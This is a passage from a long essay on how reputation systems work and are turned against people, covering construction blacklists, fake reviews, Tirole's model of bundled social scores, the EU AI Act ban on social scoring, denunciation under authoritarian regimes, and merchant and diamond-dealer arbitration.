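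In 2016 the companies settled with 771 claimants. Hazards (2016) estimated the compensation at £50 million, an average of about £65,000 each, and the legal fees at another £25 million. The law firm Leigh Day, in *Blacklisted workers win compensation and apology from construction companies* (2016), reported that the companies had apologised in open court and admitted causing loss of employment. The union GMB (2016) counted 3,213 people on the list, so the claimants were fewer than a quarter of them.

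Regulations introduced in 2010 prohibited blacklists of trade unionists. In 2014 MPs on the Scottish Affairs Committee said that firms that did not make proper amends for blacklisting should get no public contracts. According to Brightmine's *Strengthening of blacklisting protections*, from 2027 the Employment Rights Act 2025 will extend the 2010 protection to lists compiled by third parties or produced by predictive technology.

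### Who steers gossip

No one is in charge of gossip, but the people who pass it on have interests of their own. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, worked out when a gossip benefits from lying. In their model, a gossip describes an absent person to a listener, who believes the description and acts on it. The gossip shares some fraction of both people's gains and losses.

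Suppose Ann could do Carl a favour that would leave her 1 worse off and him 5 better off. She will do it only if Carl helps others, so she asks Ben, who shares half of her gains and losses and a twentieth of Carl's. If Ben's praise persuades her, he loses 0.5 through Ann and gains 0.25 through Carl, so he will call Carl a cheat whether or not it is true. If Carl were Ben's brother and Ben shared half of his gains too, Ben would lose 0.5 and gain 2.5, so he would praise Carl whatever Carl was like. In both cases Ben's answer depends on his loyalties, so Ann learns nothing from it about Carl.

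Gossip is more reliable when Ann is choosing a business partner. If she and Carl would both gain from working together honestly, anyone who wishes them both well has a reason to tell her truthfully that Carl is reliable. A cheat's close friend may still vouch for him.

Real listeners are less trusting than the ones in the model. Ann probably knows that Carl is Ben's brother and will discount what he says. Wu and colleagues also point out that people who find out who has spoken badly of them may retaliate. Even so, players in Samu and Takács's Budapest experiment sent more negative messages about rivals than about others, as one would expect from the model.

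A lie is harder to discount when several people tell it. In the 2008 experiment by Sommerfeld and colleagues, a false comment had little influence while it was in the minority. But a few popular people can make a minority opinion sound like the majority's. Suppose five people in a village of 50 agree on a false story, and everyone else asks three people at random before making up their mind. The chance of hearing the story from at least two of the three is about 2 percent. If the five include the shopkeeper and the priest, whom everyone talks to, so that half of all enquiries reach one of the five, the chance rises to 50 percent.

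People with this much influence can also help a group cooperate. In the model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, a group could sustain cooperation if its members took about a third of their opinions from one common source. A respected elder can therefore settle disagreements that would otherwise divide a village, but the village depends on the elder being fair. Influential people can also cause trouble without conspiring. Ranchers in Shasta County tended to side with other ranchers, which left the ranchette owners with few allies.

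### Fake reviews and pile-ons

When anyone can post a rating, strangers can manipulate a reputation much as a clique can in a village. In 2014 Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, where only paying guests could. Independent hotels, which had more to gain from faking reviews than big chains did, had relatively more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, and hotels next to them had relatively more bad reviews there. The comparison isn't enough to identify which reviews were fake, but honest guests have little reason to produce this pattern.

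Sellers can also hire people to fake purchases. In a 2015 study, Haitao Xu and colleagues spent two months watching five underground markets for this service and found more than 11,000 sellers using them. These sellers could build a reputation at least ten times as fast as honest ones, and the platforms caught and penalised only 2.2 percent of them.

Inflated ratings make it easier to lower a rival's score than to raise one's own, because a bad review lowers the average more when honest ratings are closer to the top of the scale. A hotel with 50 reviews and an average of 4.0 stars needs 50 fake five-star reviews to reach 4.5. A rival with 50 reviews and an average of 4.5 falls below 4.0 after nine fake one-star reviews.

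In *Wealth Inequality Is Even Worse in Reputation Economies* (2016), the novelist Cory Doctorow warned that a hostile group could use Peeple, an app for rating people, to wreck someone's job and private life by all giving them one star. Peeple's founders then promised to let users remove negative reviews, which Doctorow thought would make the app worse than useless. Strangers who see someone's one-star average have no comment to check it against, unlike the news-site readers who cancelled out fake down-votes.

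Doctorow also describes a slower kind of fraud on eBay. A seller spends months or years selling cheap, ordinary goods and collecting praise, then lists several expensive items at once, takes the money and vanishes. The ratings are genuine, so a search for fake ones won't catch the fraud. The formula by Kolonin and colleagues, which gives more weight to ratings for larger deals, would make the trick harder, because the seller would first need to complete some large sales honestly.

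### Reputation that compounds

Doctorow mainly argues that reputation accumulates like wealth. In his 2003 novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, people spend "Whuffie", a score based on what others think of them. People with a lot of it get more chances to do admirable things, and they take the credit when things go well and blame others when they don't. In his essay he adds that well-known people can go bankrupt with other people's money and soon raise another fortune.

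A simple calculation supports the first part of the argument. Suppose two equally good architects have each completed one admired building. Each new client chooses between them with probabilities equal to their shares of the admired buildings so far, and every new building is a success. In the long run, each architect's share is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100 percent. Half the time, one ends up with at least three times as many admired buildings as the other, only because of early luck.

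Official scores can develop the same problem, as they did in the first trials of Kolonin and colleagues' formula. But a scorer who notices the problem can change the formula, as Kolonin and colleagues did. Everyday judgement has no formula that someone could change to give a town's less famous architects a chance.

Reputation can also be easier to lose than money, since a scandal can destroy a career overnight. Doctorow doubts that bad behaviour hurts famous people much, because many people admire bullies as decisive. Whether he is right probably depends on whether the people who suffer from the behaviour are also the ones whose opinion matters.

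### Spotting capture and undoing it

These forms of capture differ in how many people must take part, who can notice them, and what can correct them.

| Form of capture | Who has to take part | Who can notice | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform flatters cheats | A few managers | Anyone able to compare marks with refunds | A regulator or researchers with access to the data |
| A judge takes bribes | One judge, or enough of a panel | An auditor | Dismissal, with pay high enough to make that a threat |
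| Firms keep a secret list | A few people in each firm | Insiders | A leak and a search warrant |
| A clique steers gossip | A few influential people, or many others | Neighbours who know their loyalties | A trusted witness from outside the clique |
| Sellers buy fake reviews | The seller and hired strangers | The platform | Accepting reviews only from real customers |

Each company in the Consulting Association usually had one senior contact and no more than two or three others who dealt with Kerr, so fewer than 200 people at a time were probably enough to run a list that affected thousands for 16 years. To shut the same workers out by gossip alone, the companies would have had to persuade hiring managers all over the country, many of whom would have known some of the men or heard a different story. A government that keeps a list for political ends needs even fewer willing helpers, because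 the law can oblige everyone else to act on it.

Official capture is also easier to end because fewer people are involved. The association closed within weeks of the ICO seizing its files, whereas no regulator can shut down a rumour. The cards also listed the workers' names and the companies that had asked about them, which gave the workers' lawyers evidence to use in court. If the companies' managers had only warned one another in the pub, some of the same people would still have lost work, and they would have had almost no evidence to show a judge.

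## How each system is turned against people

A hotel that buys fake reviews wants more guests and has nothing against the people it misleads. But a ruler can use reputation to make people obey, and neighbours can use it to hurt someone who has done nothing wrong.

In *Digital Dystopia*, the French economist Jean Tirole worked out how a ruler could turn reputation against people without force, only by controlling what they learn about one another. He calls the work "(social) science fiction" and does not claim that governments or platforms have already done this on a large scale.

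### Why publicity makes people behave

In Tirole's model, everyone can do a good deed, such as handing in a lost wallet, that is worth *e* to someone else and costs the doer *c*. People care about others to different degrees, measured by a number *v* between 0 and 1, and doing the deed gives them satisfaction worth *v* × *e*. They also want to look caring, and φ measures how strongly they want this. *D* is how much more caring others think people are if they do the deed than if they don't.

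People do the deed if their *v* is above a threshold *v*\*, where the satisfaction and the better name together just cover the cost:

*v*\* × *e* − *c* + φ × *D*(*v*\*) = 0

Suppose people's motives, *v*, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Those above the threshold *v*\* average halfway between *v*\* and 1, and those below it average halfway between 0 and *v*\*. The gap *D* between the two averages is therefore one half wherever the threshold lies.

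Let *e* be 1 and *c* be 0.8. If only the owner of the wallet learns who returned it, φ might be 0.2. The threshold is then 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and 30 percent of people hand wallets in. If the state publishes who does and who doesn't, strangers find out too, which might raise φ to 0.6. The threshold then falls to 0.5, and half of all people hand wallets in. Publishing the record does good here because the owner gains more from getting the wallet back than the finder loses by returning it.

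Publicity does harm when the deed hardly matters. Suppose a birthday greeting to a near stranger is worth 0.2 to the recipient and takes 0.25 in effort to send. With φ at 0.6, everybody sends one, although for the least caring quarter of people the effort outweighs the combined pleasure of sender and recipient. Tirole's example is a character in the television series *Black Mirror* who has to smile constantly to protect her rating.

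### One mark for decency and obedience

The state might also watch whether people obey, for instance whether they attend rallies or keep quiet about a scandal. Tirole assumes that people choosing whom to deal with want to know who is decent and don't care who is loyal. If the state published decency and loyalty separately, loyalty would not improve anyone's reputation, and people who dislike obeying would not obey.

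A ruler gets more obedience from an official score by bundling, which means mixing conduct that other people care about with conduct that only the ruler cares about. The ruler publishes a single mark for each person, and only people who are both decent and obedient get a good one. A decent woman who skips the ruler's rally gets the same bad mark as a thief, so she may go to avoid being taken for one.

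At this stage Tirole assumes that nobody would do the good deed without the reward of a better name, so let its cost rise to 1. Let φ also be 1, and suppose people care only about what strangers think. Four people in five dislike obeying slightly, at a cost of 0.1, and the fifth will never obey. Tirole's equations then give these results:

| What the state publishes | People who do the good deed | People who obey |
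|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Deeds and obedience separately | 50% | 0% |
| One mark for both | 28% | 28% |

When an official score measures obedience together with decency, people obey more but behave less decently. A good mark is harder to earn, and a bad mark is less shameful because it may only mean that its holder refused to obey.

A ruler will accept this loss if he values obedience enough. In the example, he will bundle if one person's obedience is worth more than about 0.6 to him, where the good deed is worth 1 to whoever benefits. If half the population will never obey, bundling makes only 15 percent obey, and the threshold rises to about 1.7. Bundling therefore suits an autocratic ruler with docile subjects.

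A bundled mark can still be popular. Without any mark, nobody in the example does the deed. With the bundled mark, even someone who never obeys gains about 0.28 from strangers' better behaviour and loses only 0.13 in reputation. He would be better off if the state published only deeds, but a ruler who wants obedience will not do that.

### What bundling needs

Bundling works when the people judging someone are strangers to her. Tirole distinguishes strong ties, the lasting relationships of family, friends and neighbours, from weak ties, such as passing dealings in a large city or through an app. Friends of the woman who skips rallies already know from experience how she treats people. They learn nothing from her official mark, so obeying would not improve their opinion of her. The ranchers of Shasta County, who knew one another's conduct at first hand, would have been hard to control in this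 way.

Strong ties protect a person less if her friends see only part of her conduct, or if they take disloyalty as a sign of bad character. Strong ties also don't stop a state from using force. Tirole mentions the Uyghurs as a people in China who have strong ties and would lose a lot by obeying, and the Chinese state has detained large numbers of them.

The ruler must also suppress rival ratings. A private firm with the same data would leave loyalty out of its ratings, because its customers want to know only who is decent. Everyone would then consult the firm, and the official score would lose its influence. Tirole notes that China's failure to give private credit scores permanent licences fits this reasoning, though he does not know whether this was the motive.

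Finally, the ruler has to keep to his own formula. If he gave his critics bad marks out of spite, regardless of their other conduct, people would soon learn that the mark was no guide to decency and ignore it. So everyone has to know how the state computes the mark, but not which part of it a person failed. A law requiring scorers to publish their formulas would therefore not stop bundling, but one requiring them to report each kind of conduct separately would.

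Organisations without police can also bundle unrelated behaviour into one score or penalty. Booking.com's default hotel ranking depends partly on whether a hotel pays its commission on time, which matters to Booking.com but hardly to guests. A church can use the same penalty, excommunication, for drunkenness and dissent. In *Bear v. Reformed Mennonite Church*, heard by Pennsylvania's supreme court, the church had excommunicated a man for criticising its excommunication policy. A benevolent government could use bundling to make people contribute to a public good, such as cleaner air, but in Tirole's model those people would then be less kind to their own circle.

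### Guilt by association

A ruler can add to the pressure by giving a bad mark to anyone who keeps company with the disobedient. If each acquaintance in the example is worth 0.3 to each side, 80 percent of people obey under this rule, compared with 28 percent under bundling alone. About 37 percent are model citizens, who do the good deed, obey, and avoid everyone who disobeys. Another 43 percent don't do the deed, so they get a bad mark anyway, and they obey only so that the model citizens won't drop them. The remaining 20 percent disobey, and each loses 37 percent of their acquaintances.

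The rule fails if all ties are strong, because people who judge their friends firsthand have no reason to protect an official mark. But most people have both kinds of tie, and someone who depends on the good opinion of strangers may drop an old friend to keep it. The rule can also fail if people value company enough. When everybody refuses to obey, anyone who wants a good mark has to live without company. In the example, universal refusal can last if an acquaintance is worth 0.5 or more.

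There is little evidence that any state has applied such a rule to a score. LPE Project's *Data Nationalization in the Shadow of Social Credit Systems* discussed a possible version of China's system in which a government critic's relatives and friends would lose points along with her, but China has no national score.

### The European ban on social scoring

The European Union's AI Act includes a ban on social scoring, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(c) sets three conditions, and all of them must hold:

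- Someone sells an AI system, puts one into service or uses one.
- The system evaluates or classifies people or groups using data that span some length of time. The data can concern how people behave socially or their "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics".
- The score leads to worse treatment that either takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity".

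The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a town that scores its residents' trustworthiness. Residents lose points for returning library books late, putting rubbish out on the wrong day or volunteering too little, and those with low scores lose public benefits. The Act's ban on such scoring covers firms as well as governments, and it can apply when one organisation produces the score and another uses it. It still applies when a person adds their own assessment, if the AI's score plays a sufficiently important part in the decision. It can also cover rewards, because favouring some people puts others at a disadvantage.

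Under the guidelines, much scoring falls outside the ban. Lenders may still score borrowers on relevant financial data. Passengers' ratings of a driver are not covered unless an AI system combines them with other information to evaluate the driver in a way that meets all three conditions. Scores for companies are mostly outside the ban too. The guidelines are not binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the ban.

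The condition about unrelated contexts targets bundling. A state that used AI to combine loyalty and honesty in one score, then refused people flats because of it, would very probably break the law. The case would be harder if the state only published the scores and left strangers to shun people, as in Tirole's model, because a court would have to decide whether shunning counts as treatment. The ban also applies only when AI is used. The Consulting Association kept thousands of building workers out of jobs with index cards and a telephone, which the ban would not have covered, though data protection law did.

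Breaching the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a post in the same Future of Privacy Forum series, found that no authority had announced any action over social scoring, and dated the power to enforce the ban from August 2025. But digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report* (2026), a summary on a Portuguese government site, says the enforcement rules did not yet apply when the Commission reviewed the bans this spring. The Commission had received no reports of breaches. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has had its own powers to investigate and enforce the rules on prohibited practices, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

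If no breaches have been reported, the ban may have deterred people, or hardly anyone may have looked for them. People whose files an agency picks for inspection seldom know that a score was the reason.

### Punishing people for being generous

Groups without a ruler also punish the wrong people. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008) had students around the world play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player could gain by keeping their tokens and sharing in what the others contributed. After seeing what each member had contributed, players could spend one token to take three from someone else.

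When participants in an experiment could pay to punish others in their group, those in some of the 16 participant pools punished only low contributors, while those in others punished high contributors just as much. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* lists Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich among the places where students quickly learned to cooperate. In Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, many students paid to punish people who had contributed more than they had, even though those contributions benefited everyone else in the group, including the punishers. In some places this cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment.

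Revenge explains part of this. The players did not know who had fined them, but a selfish player could guess that it was a generous one and retaliate in the next round. Others may have resented people whose generosity made them look mean. In a study of the Hawthorne works near Chicago around 1930, factory workers similarly mocked fast colleagues as "rate-busters" and hit them on the arm, because they feared that the company would respond to higher output by cutting their pay per piece. The same conduct can look generous to one group and disloyal to another, and the people nearest to it decide which view prevails.

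Herrmann and colleagues found that students punished cooperators more in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. This suggests that people misuse everyday judgement most where courts are weak and they most need an alternative. However, the comparison covers only 16 groups and cannot establish causation. The economist Herbert Gintis linked the pattern to democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* notes that students in China, which has little political freedom, rarely punished cooperators.

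The game tested fines, not gossip. In Simpson and colleagues' experiment, people who received fines tended to retaliate but people who received bad moral ratings did not, so gossip may be safer. But gossip does little to protect a generous person in a group that dislikes generosity, since it spreads that dislike as easily as any other.

### A bad name that children inherit

In 2018 the anthropologist Ruth Mace and colleagues described a farming community in south-west China where people called some households *zhu*. Neighbours believed that members of these households, especially the women who headed them, could poison food by supernatural means. Daughters often inherited the label from their mothers.

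Mace and colleagues mapped who gave gifts to whom, who helped on whose farm and who had children together. Zhu households had fewer of these ties with the rest of the community and more with one another. Everybody knew who the zhu were, yet the researchers found no evidence that these families were less cooperative than others. They think the label probably began as a way of harming female rivals, and that fear of catching the trait may help the belief persist.

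That fear has the same effect as Tirole's guilt by association, though nobody designed it. A woman who doubts the story gains little by eating at a zhu house and risks her own reputation. The zhu families also rely on one another, much as Tirole expects shunned dissenters to form a community of their own over time.

The zhu label is much harder to get rid of than an ordinary false rumour. A tenant falsely accused of wrecking a flat can ask the landlord to confirm that it is undamaged, but nobody accuses a zhu woman of any particular act, so she has nothing to disprove. Cooperating more doesn't help her either, because her neighbours did not base the label on how cooperative she was.

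States have also given families bad names. Around 1950 China's Communist Party gave rural families class labels such as "landlord" and "poor peasant". Children inherited the labels from their fathers, and a bad one could shut them out of schooling, jobs and marriage. These labels did more widespread harm than any village belief could, because officials applied them everywhere. In 1979 the Party removed the landlord and rich-peasant labels from most of the people who still had them, but no one has the authority to do the same for the zhu.

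### Shaming by strangers

Far more people can shame someone online than in a village. In December 2013 Justine Sacco, an American publicist, posted a joke about AIDS and race to about 170 followers and then boarded an 11-hour flight to Cape Town. By the time she landed, strangers all over the world were abusing her, and her employer soon dismissed her. She later said she had meant to mock the complacency of people like herself.

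Most people who criticised her probably felt they had done very little. Suppose one person in a hundred who sees a tasteless joke rebukes whoever made it. In a village of 200, the joker hears from two people. If a million people see the joke online, she hears from 10,000, even though each has written only what the two villagers would have said. Someone in the village may also notice that she has had enough, whereas nobody online is responsible for how much criticism she receives in total.

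Too many angry replies can also weaken the criticism. In experiments published in 2018, the psychologists Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin showed people offensive posts with angry replies. People thought worse of the same reply when it appeared among many similar ones, because the number of replies made them feel sorry for the offender.

The philosophers Paul Billingham and Tom Parr argued in two 2020 articles that public shaming is sometimes right, because it upholds norms that nobody else enforces. They said it must be necessary to uphold the norm and in proportion to the wrong. It must also respect the person's privacy, avoid abuse and leave a way back into the community, and the people who shame others must be accountable for what they do.

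The treatment of Sacco was disproportionate and abusive by Billingham and Parr's tests, and her critics never had to answer for it. Billingham and Parr think most online shaming fails these tests. One could object that the tests are too demanding for individuals, since someone who writes a mild rebuke can't know whether 10 or 10,000 others will do the same. The tests are still useful to someone deciding whether to join in, who can see how many people have already replied. Platforms can use them too, since they can see the total number of replies and slow the spread of a post.

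### Neighbours who inform

The most dangerous arrangement lets people pursue local grudges through an authority that can punish. A man who wants to ruin his neighbour by gossip has to convince many people, some of whom know them both. If the state invites denunciations, he only has to convince one official, who may never have met either of them.

The sociologist Patrick Bergemann compared denunciation under three regimes in *Judge Thy Neighbor* (2019). During the Spanish Inquisition, many people denounced others as heretics to save themselves. In seventeenth-century Russia, subjects had a duty to report insults to the tsar's honour. In Nazi Germany, citizens sent the authorities large numbers of petty and false complaints. Bergemann found that loyalty and moral outrage mattered less than one might think. Where authorities offered rewards or made threats, people informed for gain or self-protection,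 and where they did neither, people often informed out of personal resentment.

An authority can therefore control a population with fewer police than its reputation suggests. The historian Robert Gellately studied Gestapo files from the Würzburg area on people suspected of friendships or sexual relations with Jews, and found that more than half of the cases had begun with a denunciation from the public. The figure covers only the files that survived, but it shows how much the police relied on neighbours. Bergemann's account also helps to explain why a regime may tolerate false reports. Even a false accusation made to settle a private score makes other people more careful, which benefits the regime.

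East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, recruited informers systematically. The usual estimate is that it had about 189,000 in 1989, in a country of some 16 million people. Many informed on friends and colleagues, and their strong ties to these people made the reports valuable. When the files opened in 1992, the dissident Vera Wollenberger learned that her husband had informed on her. In Tirole's model, strong ties protect people because friends know more than the state does, but this protection disappears when a friend tells the state what he knows.

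Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) tried to measure the lasting damage done by the Stasi's informers. The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted one another, so comparing places with many and few informers would be misleading. Its district offices also differed in how heavily they recruited, so Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted one another and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment.

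The method assumes that counties on either side of a border were otherwise alike, which nobody can fully prove. If the estimates are right, the informers' work was still harming people long after the Stasi was gone, including people it had never kept a file on.

### Courts that recruit the public

Chinese courts publicly expose people who have not obeyed judgments so that their neighbours will shame them. Tirole mentions large street screens that showed the faces of people on blacklists. In 2018 a court in Hejiang county, Sichuan, had a cinema show pictures of people who had not obeyed judgments before the main film. In 2019 the high court of Hebei province introduced a program inside the messaging app WeChat that showed users any such debtors within 500 metres of them. Users could also report a debtor who seemed able to pay.

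These displays pass some of Billingham and Parr's tests more easily than an online mob does. A court has examined the debt, the debtor knows who published his name, and paying should get him off the list. However, a map of nearby debtors is hard to reconcile with privacy, and shaming can't make a man pay if he has no money. The penalties also affect his family, because the Supreme People's Court's rules on spending bar a debtor from sending his children to expensive private schools.

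American states also shame people publicly, as China does. Many publish the names of sex offenders under "Megan's laws", and some publish the names of people who owe tax. In a study published in 2018, Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Ugo Troiano tested the tax lists by sending letters to more than 34,000 people in Kansas, Kentucky and Wisconsin who were behind with their taxes. Letters that made the public list more prominent led people who owed less than $2,500 to pay more often, but had no clear effect on people who owed more.

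## Dividing the work between people and institutions

When an American state publishes the names of people who owe tax, officials decide who goes on the list and leave the shaming to the public. An institution can take on any of the four jobs of a reputation system and leave the others to the people involved. This division affects what the institution has to find out, how much power it gains, and how much its mistakes can harm an innocent person.

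### A judge without police

The best-known theory of such a division concerns the Champagne fairs, which drew merchants from much of Europe to north-eastern France in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A merchant who cheated there could be far away before his victim noticed. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, proposed that a judge could keep merchants honest without the power to arrest them or seize their goods, as long as he kept a record.

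In their model, traders never meet the same partner twice. Before a deal, each pays the judge to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgement against him, and if either does, they don't trade. A trader who is cheated can pay to bring a complaint, and the judge can award him damages. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judge records this and tells the next trader who asks.

Suppose an honest deal earns each trader 1 and cheating earns 7. The judge's fee is a third, a complaint costs 3, and half of any damages is lost to the cost of moving money between distant places. Each deal is worth nine-tenths as much to a trader as the one before it, because it is further in the future. After any deal, an honest trader's future trade is worth 6, net of the judge's fees.

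If the damages cost the cheat 6, they cancel the extra 6 he earned by cheating instead of trading honestly. He is just willing to pay, since refusing would lose him future trade worth 6. His victim receives 3, which just covers the cost of complaining. The cheat would refuse to pay higher damages, while lower damages would make cheating profitable and leave victims with no reason to complain. If traders dealt with each other more often, the judge would have more room for error.

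In the model, only traders who have asked about a partner can complain about him afterwards. This stops traders from saving the fee and leaving others to keep track of cheats, because they need to ask to protect themselves, and in asking they learn whom to shun. The record can be very short, since the judge only needs to list unpaid judgements. A trader whom he wrongly condemns can pay the damages and go on trading, so he keeps his livelihood.

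The judge could threaten to invent an unpaid judgement against an honest trader unless the trader bribes him. Milgrom and colleagues show that the trader may do best to refuse and skip one deal, because he expects a judge who has been paid once to demand more every time. The judge then loses a fee and gains nothing. This protection is weaker than the protection against cheats. With the figures above, it works only if cheating earns no more than about 6.3. At 7, a trader would rather pay a small bribe, cheat his partner and leave the trade for good. Milgrom and colleagues admit that they have not solved the harder problem of a cheat who pays the judge to hide a genuine judgement.

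A state that can seize a debtor's property makes the enquiries unnecessary, which would save each trader in the example a third of his profit. Milgrom and colleagues therefore think state courts replaced merchant judges because they were cheaper, not because trade had been impossible without them. But courts may do less to build trust. In *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, Kuwabara ran web experiments that imitated an online market and found that reputation systems could strengthen people's trust in others generally, while enforcement by contract did not.

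### What the historians found

The Champagne fairs do not seem to have worked like this. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, reviewed the historical evidence and concluded that "there were no private judges". The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and from the 1170s they appointed fair-wardens to police the fairs. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could appeal against the wardens' decisions, as a Genoese merchant did in 1306 when they dismissed his claim for a debt. Towns and the church ran competing courts, which foreign merchants also chose to use.

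Kadens (2012), in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant*, disputes the related belief that medieval merchants across Europe shared one customary law. She argues that most commercial law that spread widely came from contracts and statutes, and that merchants could manage with differing local customs because brokers helped them.

Edwards and Ogilvie do not deny that reputation mattered at the fairs, and the wardens used exclusion as a penalty. If a debtor had left Champagne, they asked the authorities wherever he was to make him pay. After at least three letters, they could threaten to ban every merchant under those authorities from the fairs. In 1299–1300 they threatened London's merchants because the mayor had decided that a Florentine in the city owed nothing. A ban gave foreign courts a reason to take a debt seriously, but it punished merchants who had no part in the dispute. The process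 was also slow, and London delayed the wardens for seven years.

The fairs also declined because the public authorities that had protected foreign merchants for a century drove them away within a generation, which the model leaves out. The French crown took over Champagne in 1285, and in January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. The crown also repeatedly extorted money from Italian merchants, and from 1303 it banned exports of wool and undyed cloth. By about 1315 the fairs were in serious decline.

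The model is still useful as an argument about what a short record could do. But the history of the fairs supports a different division of work, in which public courts judged disputes and enforced their rulings while merchants chose whom to trade with and which court to use.

### Diamond dealers

There is much better evidence about the Diamond Dealers Club, a private system in New York that Bernstein (1992) studied in *Opting Out of the Legal System*. Its 2,000 members often bought and sold on credit, sealing a deal with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche". Before admitting a dealer, the club displayed his photograph for ten days so that members could object. He also had to agree to take any dispute with another member to arbitrators the members elected, rather than to court.

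Members filed about 150 complaints a year. The club first made both sides try to settle, and only 30 to 40 complaints went to judgement. If the loser paid promptly, the arbitrators officially kept the case and the result secret. If he had not paid within ten working days, the club posted his name and picture and told the other diamond exchanges in the World Federation of Diamond Bourses, whose 20 members had promised to enforce each other's judgements.

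Much like the judge in the model, the club published only refusals to pay, so a dealer who lost an argument over a stone could pay and keep his reputation. This gave him a reason to accept the ruling. Elected dealers judged disputes, the club publicized any refusal to pay, and individual dealers decided whether to do business with the man pictured.

The arbitrators could also repair a reputation. One dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it and apologised. By then the whole club had heard the story, so the accused man brought a case over the damage to his reputation. The arbitrators ordered his accuser to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity. When neighbours hear a false story about someone, she can rarely get a remedy like this, which reaches the people who believed it.

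Arbitration was fast and secret, but dealers found its outcomes uncertain. The arbitrators did not have to explain their decisions, and many dealers thought they tended to split the difference. An appeal cost three times the original fee, and the New York courts would consider only whether the procedure had been fair. Bernstein thinks the uncertainty encouraged dealers to settle.

The system is weaker when a notice comes from another exchange, as Ernie Blom found in 2020. He had led the federation since 2012 and often praised its arbitration. The trade magazine JCK reported that a committee of the Dubai exchange had ordered him to pay $333,506.76. He had left the hearing in protest because he thought Dubai was the wrong place for the case and the arbitrators had conflicts of interest. When he didn't pay, the exchange asked the federation to warn the other exchanges about him, which he called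 the equivalent of a "death penalty" in the trade.

Blom sued the federation in Antwerp. The federation replied that it had to pass on its members' notices and could not check them all because it received about 300 a year. An institution that only passes on other people's verdicts spreads their mistakes as efficiently as their correct findings. By then, the exchange's parent body had written that the decision was not an arbitral award. The court ordered the federation not to send the notice. Blom had the money and knowledge to go to court, but a small dealer in the same position might just have paid.

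The dealers' cooperation has also weakened. *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (Richman, 2017) reports that they trust each other less and have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. The Israeli exchange has since left the federation, according to Jeweller's *WFDB loses important member over US tariff dispute*, and the exchange's president told JCK that he saw no value in staying. Each exchange that leaves gives dealers another place where they might escape a judgement, which weakens the threat of exclusion for those who remain.

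### One definition of wrong, many enforcers

The arbitrators' most important job may have been to settle what counted as cheating. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue that a community can have law without police if one public body says what is wrong and ordinary people punish it.

Their model has one seller and two buyers. The seller can gain by harming a buyer, and the buyers have different private ideas of what breaks a contract. Losing one buyer's business for a while isn't enough to deter him, but losing both buyers' business is. The buyers can't consult each other, so each needs to know what the other will treat as a breach. They can learn this from a public classification of conduct.

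A boycott also hurts the buyers who join it, so each will join only if the rules protect her often enough. Suppose one buyer mainly worries about late deliveries and the other about shoddy goods. If the rules cover only lateness, the second buyer has no reason to boycott anyone, and the seller can ignore a boycott by the first alone. Both buyers must also be able to predict future rulings, so Hadfield and Weingast think the rules have to be public, clear, stable and general. The body that interprets them has to be neutral, reason in public and let people bring evidence and arguments. A government strong enough to punish people by itself could do without these features.

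The theory implies that the rules need to protect only people whose help is essential to enforcement. A tenant register can work while ignoring tenants' interests, because landlords enforce it and tenants don't. The safeguard also depends on punishers losing something when they punish. A landlord with ten applicants loses almost nothing by refusing the one on a list, so he may go along with a bad rule that he would not make sacrifices to uphold. The ruler in Tirole's model of bundling exploits the same weakness, since strangers avoid people with bad marks to protect themselves.

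Hadfield and Weingast also say their arrangement can fail if people's views are too far apart for any common set of rules, if the body is erratic or corrupt, or if people are unsure whether others will follow the new rules or the old customs. This uncertainty makes it hard to impose a new official definition of good conduct on a place that already has its own.

### Rules made by the people they bind

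The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had made their own rules for sharing pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water. Some of these arrangements had lasted for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she looked for conditions that the successful communities shared and the failures lacked. Three of these conditions are directly relevant to reputation.

One way to divide the work is to let most people affected by the rules take part in changing them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the citizens themselves had decided by 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the common pasture in summer than he could feed through the winter. The rule suited local conditions, and cheating was easy to spot and hard to excuse because everyone could count cows.

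Another is that penalties start small and grow with the seriousness and repetition of the offence. In some Japanese villages, guards who caught a person breaking the rules of the common forest could demand a little cash or saké. A small penalty reminds someone who has made a mistake or had a bad year that others have noticed, and it leaves him a place in the community that he still wants to keep. The Shasta County ranchers similarly moved from a telephone call to gossip to threats. The diamond club suspended dealers more often than it expelled them, partly because an expelled dealer had nothing left to lose and might sue. Many registers have only one penalty, putting a name on the list, and people can react to it the same way for a late payment as for a fraud.

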